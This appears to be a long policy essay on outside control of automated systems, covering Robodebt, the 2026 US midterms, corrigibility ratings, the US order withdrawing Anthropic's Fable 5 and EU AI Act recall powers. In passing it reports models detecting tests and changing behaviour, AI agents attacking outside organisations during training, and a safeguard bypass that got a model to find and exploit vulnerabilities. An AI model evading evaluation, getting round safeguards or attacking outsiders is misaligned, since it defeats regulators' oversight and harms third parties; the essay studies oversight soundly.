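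Officials knew of the legal problem before the first demand went out. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a memo stating that the law would have to change. A royal commission later found that the proposal then sent to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

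People who challenged their debts often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in many cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Beach considers that the scheme was certainly clearly unlawful by 2017, more than two years before it ended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate complaints and recommend changes, but could not order the department to stop. Voters re-elected the governing coalition in 2016 and 2019.

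The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain why the department could hold out for so long. Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining organisation, leaving it (exit) and complaining to it (voice). ChatGPT's subscribers could do both when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and their cancellations cost the company money. People who need social security have no other agency to go to, and giving up their benefits would not have cancelled an alleged past debt. They could only complain, and the department could answer their complaints one case at a time.

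Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, said the government had claimed $2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and seized her tax refund. InnovationAus reported that the benefits agency, Centrelink, cancelled the debt in September 2019 as the court date approached. Her lawyers continued the case anyway because they wanted a ruling on averaging itself.

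On 27 November 2019, after the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Amato got her refund back with $92 in interest. A week earlier, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). The orders covered only Amato's debt, but the prospect of losing in court had already led the government to change the practice for everyone.

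### Refunds, compensation and the 2022 election

Stopping the scheme did not compensate the people it had harmed. On 19 November 2019, the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The government promised to cancel the unlawful debts and refund what it had collected. It had repaid $707.9 million when the parties settled, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). In the settlement, the government agreed to pay another $112 million without admitting liability. After legal costs, this came to about $260 each for the roughly 394,000 people who qualified.

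A settlement of this kind binds people who took no part in the negotiations, so a judge has to approve it. Justice Murphy appointed barristers to argue for the absent members and heard 680 objections. About 202,000 of the 648,000 members received nothing from the settlement but lost the right to sue over the same matters. The judge found their claims weak, because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other records these members had supplied rather than from averages. He allowed only the 680 objectors to leave the class action at that stage. He found that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful.

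The 2022 election changed what evidence people could use in court. Voters removed the government of Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had agreed in 2015 that officials should develop the Robodebt scheme. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the incoming Labor government had promised a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The inquiry published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021.

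Two members of the class action used those documents to seek a late appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or did not care, that they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, including $35 million for the company that financed the appeal. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS, so payments would average about $3,500 if the fund is fully used.

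| Date | Channel | What it achieved | Time since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Test case in court | End of debts based on averaging alone | 4 years 4 months |
| June 2021 | Class action | Binding declarations and $112 million | 5 years 11 months |
| July 2023 | Royal commission, after a change of government | Public findings and new evidence | 8 years |
| June 2026 | Reopened class action | Up to $548.5 million more | 10 years 11 months |
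| July 2028 (expected) | Court-approved payment scheme | Last individually assessed payments | 13 years |

The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Because the parties settled, no court tried the claim that particular officials had knowingly broken the law. The compensation came from public funds, so the ministers and officials who kept the scheme running personally paid almost none of it, which means that s in the incentive model was low for them too.

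The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the government later committed $22.1 million over four years to stronger oversight, according to The Adviser's *Robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement*. The election alone would not have compensated anyone, and the claimants' lawyers needed documents the inquiry uncovered to bring the new claim.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

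In the US elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

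The poll's detailed figures concern data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their congressional vote and another 33% a major factor. Someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having an opinion on how AI models behave. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

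Other issues mattered more to voters. They most often chose the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to exit polls by CBS News (2026). Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in a much larger poll wanted to express opposition to President Trump. Most Republicans did not want a data centre near them either, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Their votes did not show that they disagreed with the party's candidates about data centres.

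Voters gave clearer instructions through ballot measures because each measure covered a single proposal. They approved 40 of 41 measures to limit the construction of data centres or related equipment, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. But these measures regulate construction, so a company can obey them without changing its models.

Elections can also change policy before anyone votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted the state as a centre of AI development but announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut it down. Abbott lost to an opponent who dismissed the halt as "in name only".

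Election winners do not have full control of the law. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. When there are more veto players, or their preferences are further apart, there tend to be fewer changes that all of them will accept.

Suppose AI laws are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness and the current law is at 3. Each veto player accepts any new law that is closer to its preference than the current law is. A House majority that prefers 8 accepts anything above 3, and a Senate majority that prefers 6 accepts anything between 3 and 9. If the president prefers 4, he accepts anything between 3 and 5, so all three can agree on a slightly stricter law. If he prefers 2, he rejects every stricter law.

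Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. These obstacles would also slow a majority that wanted to abuse its power over AI companies.

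Committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, so the election may produce new evidence sooner than new law, as the Australian election did. In the states, Democrats gained six governorships and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general will be able to sue companies under existing law.

### Rating outside authority over AI

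*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compares six governance arrangements and offers a scale for how far outsiders can correct an AI system. Rost calls this dimension corrigibility and asks whether anyone outside has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system.

| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | A law gives outsiders power to correct, change or halt the system, and they have demonstrably used it |
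| Adequate | Outsiders have such authority and have used it, but its scope or enforcement is limited |
| Strained | Correction depends mainly on voluntary, internal or indirect means; outside authority is limited or contested |
| Failing | No outside mechanism can correct or halt the system |

Rost separately rates non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The corresponding test for AI is whether the people affected by a decision can effectively challenge it.

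| Arrangement | Outside correction | Non-domination | Main reason for the correction rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that predict reoffending for US courts | Adequate | Strained | Courts and states have restricted or dropped them, but no single authority covers them all |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices with AI | Strong | Adequate | It can order recalls and require changes |
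| EU AI Act | Adequate | Strained | Authorities may withdraw systems, but many lack the capacity to enforce the law |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, as a model for AI | Strained | Strained | States can leave the nuclear treaty, and enforcement depends on the UN Security Council |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained | It cannot require changes or block a release |
| Leading developers' voluntary commitments | Strained | Failing | Developers can correct their own models, but nobody can compel them |

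Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile with the definitions. The voluntary commitments score higher than the British institute because Rost gives developers credit for correcting themselves. But self-correction is technical correctability, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably choose "failing". The EU AI Act gets "adequate", which requires authorities to have used their powers, although the paper describes most of the bodies involved as not yet operational. The scale also leaves out speed. Australia's courts would probably score at least "adequate" for Robodebt because they had the authority and used it, even though they did so more than four years after the scheme began.

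One person assigned all the ratings, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. The most relevant hypothesis is that outside correction depends more on how lawmakers design an institution than on how capable the AI is. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a model's inner workings, but people need some understanding of a decision to contest it. Six cases are too few to establish the hypothesis, especially because the arrangements for the most capable models are also the newest and legally weakest.

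Rost considers one FDA procedure especially suitable for AI in other fields. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a defined range of changes to a device, and a change outside that range may need a new review. This lets the manufacturer make routine corrections quickly without letting it make any update it likes. The procedure works only if the regulator can tell which changes fall within the range. Rost cites research in which advanced models detected with nearly 80% accuracy when they were being tested, and he reports that such models adjust their behaviour in response. A regulator that relied on such tests could have full legal power to withdraw a model but see no reason to do so.

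## When a government orders a model offline

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours, although Congress had never passed a law for taking AI models out of service. The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers. Three days later, a law professor wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction, to loosen its limits on military use of its models.

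### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

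Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The words "wherever located" extended the order to foreigners inside the United States. Under a rule on "deemed exports", a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not US permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its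 other models stayed online.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations. More than 100 American organisations and agencies regained access, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own customers the next day. The cloud hosts followed. Foreign organisations still faced limits on Mythos 5 because Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over who else would receive it.

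### What each side says happened

The government has explained its reasons only in outline. In June, the Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI.

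According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. On 30 June, it added that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

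Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials, according to Axios reporting summarised by the law firm Steptoe. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a similar report in the Wall Street Journal. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic does not mention such a request in either of its statements. Sacks also considered the bypass far more dangerous than Anthropic did, and said it made a cyber weapon operable.

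If Anthropic's comparison is right, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's finding would be better evidence, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the account of that finding also comes from Anthropic.

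### Why an export law could withdraw a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through published rules. The bureau can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and confidentially. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

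Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for an order covering foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

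The larger legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable 5 a question. The weights stay on the server, and the user receives only an answer. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

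The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this is enough. The deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled information because they help people build cyberattack tools. This would justify controls on those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

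The department faced few procedural requirements. It did not have to give Anthropic advance notice or hold a public consultation. Kessler testified that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the general federal statute that lets courts review an agency's reasoning. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but arguing that the department misjudged the evidence is harder.

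The order in effect withdrew the models because Anthropic hosted them and couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that had verified everyone's nationality could have kept serving Americans. If the models had been open-weight, the order would have come too late to withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

### A voluntary framework with an order behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It takes a different approach to dangerous models, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified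 tests of their hacking abilities.

The executive order's section on this framework does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models. The two measures are legally compatible because the order leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws untouched. In practice, Commerce's letter put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary framework. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

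On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to a Reuters report in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. OpenAI agreed without receiving a published order that anyone could challenge.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part in the framework, that its definition of covered models may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find a risk. According to Slaughter and May, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected.

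### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless programming requests. Days after the return, some users complained of restrictions on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

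Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. It described these promises as continuing and expanding existing work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but does not elaborate. It is therefore unclear which of the promises Lutnick required, and customers would need to know this to check whether Anthropic was meeting the terms of its return.

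### Who could see, contest or extend the order

| Step | Who took it | What other outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Amazon's researchers | Test Fable 5 while it was online |
| Demand a change | Amazon's chief executive, according to press reports | Write to officials or to Congress, with no right to a decision |
| Decide | The Secretary of Commerce | Sue after the order |
| Carry it out | Anthropic | Nothing |
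| Check the result | Anthropic and CAISI | Test Fable 5 after its return |

The Commerce Department showed that it could cut off customers' access to a leading model in an evening, but it has not created a procedure that the public can use. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Amazon's chief executive could speak to senior officials. A legal-aid worker with equally good evidence that a model gave wrong eviction deadlines would not have had that access, or a case under export law.

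The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, but still could not see the evidence. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick, asking for the tests behind his decision and the criteria for reversing it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they also asked whether he had assessed comparable models by the same standard. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Nobody outside the administration could have compelled it to restrict them.

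Anthropic could contest the order by applying for a licence, suing or negotiating, and it chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued, asking a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had no access left to restore. A developer that wants its product back quickly has good reason to accept terms before a judge can decide whether the government had the power to impose them.

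### Speed, secrecy and the standard applied

The government had a reasonable case for acting before it was certain. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 10% chance that the bypass gave attackers Mythos 5's full hacking ability, that this would cause $500 million of damage a day, and that the suspension cost users $20 million a day. Leaving Fable 5 online would have cost an expected $50 million a day, so suspending it while experts investigated would have been sensible. If tests then reduced the chance to 1%, the expected damage would fall to $5 million a day, and the suspension should end. An emergency order like this one, which kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, therefore needs an early review.

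This calculation should count only damage that attackers could not have done with another model. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, that damage is close to zero, and even certainty about the bypass would not have justified the order. Security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. The administration also had supporters outside its own party. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called the models' potential reach into government and financial systems "very concerning".

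Secrecy also had a purpose, because publishing the technique would have taught it to attackers, and a week's notice would have given them time to use it. But the department could have published the standard it applied without revealing the technique. It could also have shown the evidence to people with security clearance, and the four House members offered to attend a classified briefing.

Anthropic objected mainly to that missing standard. It believes no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass, so ordering models offline over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did this to every developer. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Legislators have since proposed shutdown powers written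 specifically for AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating bypasses. The scale measures how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works for, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Fable 5's bypass would have rated low on new ability.

### The Defense Department's demand for fewer limits

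The earlier dispute began when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions from Claude. The main source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the department insisted on a contract that allowed it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare.

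Anthropic posed little technical risk to the department. The company supplied a fixed model and could not view the military's requests, change the model remotely or switch it off. The two limits were terms in a contract. Anthropic's usual means of correcting a model had passed to the customer, much as they do when someone downloads an open-weight model.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He formalised the risk label on 3 March.

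Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in late March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic was not one.

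Lin could test the government's reasons because the government had to produce a record. The record contained one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum had emailed Anthropic about a new contract and called the two sides "very close". She reasoned that a government that sincerely feared sabotage would not have been finishing a contract with the company it suspected.

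The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, after weighing financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals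 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On the majority's reading, a customer could see a supplier as a security risk if it openly trains a model to refuse a task the customer wants done. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the law could cover almost any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in force.

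### State control and democratic control

Officials used their power over Anthropic to attack a safeguard in February and to tighten one in June. A state that can make a developer obey can do either. State control is democratic only if the public can learn why officials acted, an independent body can overrule them, and voters can hold them responsible.

Hegseth made a democratic argument for his position, writing that "the American people" and their commander-in-chief should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But Lin pointed out that the department was always free to choose another supplier. She objected instead to punishing Anthropic for disagreeing in public.

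Anthropic had more protection in the Defense Department dispute than in June, because judges examined the government's reasons and one found most of its measures unlawful. That protection was slow and expensive, and it covered only the company. The Americans the military might surveil were not parties to the contract and could not have sued to keep its limits. Anthropic could have dropped those limits in February, and many people would have understood, since keeping them risked billions of dollars.

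Congress could decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. A statute would bind every supplier and every future Defense Secretary, so the limits would no longer depend on whether one company was willing to lose a customer.

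## Regulators' powers to restrict or recall a model

After the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, Anthropic asked for a process set out in statute, which the European Union already had. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission gained this power, along with milder ones, on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest, the power to ask questions.

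### From a question to a recall

The powers under the EU's AI Act apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of control. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, set out the main steps.

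| Step | Who can start it | What the developer can do | Publicly used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, sometimes at the request of its scientific panel | Hold the Commission to the stated purpose and deadline | Yes, in August and November |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the board of member states | Object to an outside expert who is not independent | No |
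| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The AI Office, before any of the other requests | Offer commitments | No binding commitments |
| Request to comply, mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | Respond before the measure, except in urgent cases | No |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Reply to preliminary findings, see the file, go to court | No |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. It can also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and allows evaluators to demand the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. Their access can match or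 exceed that of the developer's own employees. Amodei voluntarily offered outside evaluators similar access, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for the more severe steps of withdrawal and recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". However, the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary without strong evidence.

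The Act does not specify how a developer must correct a model, so a developer asked to reduce a risk might retrain the model, add a filter or restore an earlier version. It defines a recall only for AI systems, as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recalling a hosted model would presumably mean cutting off existing customers, but no recall can retrieve downloaded weights. A developer told to withdraw a model could comply by leaving the EU market and continue to sell the uncorrected model elsewhere.

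During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can promise a remedy of its own. The Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter, then reopen it if the developer breaks the promise. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

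A tenant who received the wrong eviction deadline could not start any of these steps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels. One lets members of the public complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The other two are for reporting violations by a model's provider, and are open only to people who work with the provider and companies that build products on its model. A housing association that built its own chatbot might qualify as one of these companies, and if its complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear its views before closing them. However, wrong eviction deadlines would probably not amount to a systemic risk.

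### What "request" means in law

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access, not the 1% that Christoph gives. A request is therefore closer to an order, though the Commission enforces it with fines and cannot switch off the model itself.

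A fine changes the incentive model. If q is the chance of a fine and F its size, a firm that looks only at its own accounts now corrects when

sH + qF > C

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the fine F is at most €600 million. If the developer puts the chance of the maximum fine at 50%, the expected fine is €300 million. Leaving other losses aside, it would pay €100 million for a filter to avoid the fine, but would not withdraw the model if that meant losing €900 million. The threat of a fine therefore works best for corrections that cost little compared with the fine.

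Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step it takes restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

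Developers also have rights before a measure takes effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces the provision that gives them the safeguards of an EU product-safety regulation. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest European equivalent to the Commerce Department's letter, and developers can read the standard for using it in advance. But the Commission wrote this rule to implement articles that do not mention interim orders, so a developer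 could argue in court that an implementing regulation cannot add such a power.

### What the Commission has used

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

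Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies may decline to answer a simple request about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 obliges the developer to answer regardless of the title. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that all the companies answered.

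On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some news reports had already described the Commission's earlier questions as an investigation. In October she had said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen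 KI-Angriffen* reported. This was an opinion, and the Commission has announced no request under Article 93 to back it up.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also pointed out that the Act may not apply to the attacks at all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused the damage during training and tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could order a company to withdraw a released model but could do little about a more dangerous one still in the laboratory.

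The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026), and 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph). In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised by Uuk).

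The public record may understate the AI Office's influence, because informal talks with developers may have led to corrections that nobody announced. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes such talks as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as the alternative when talks are not enough.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

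European regulators had taken a chatbot offline more than three years before the Commission gained its powers. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people.

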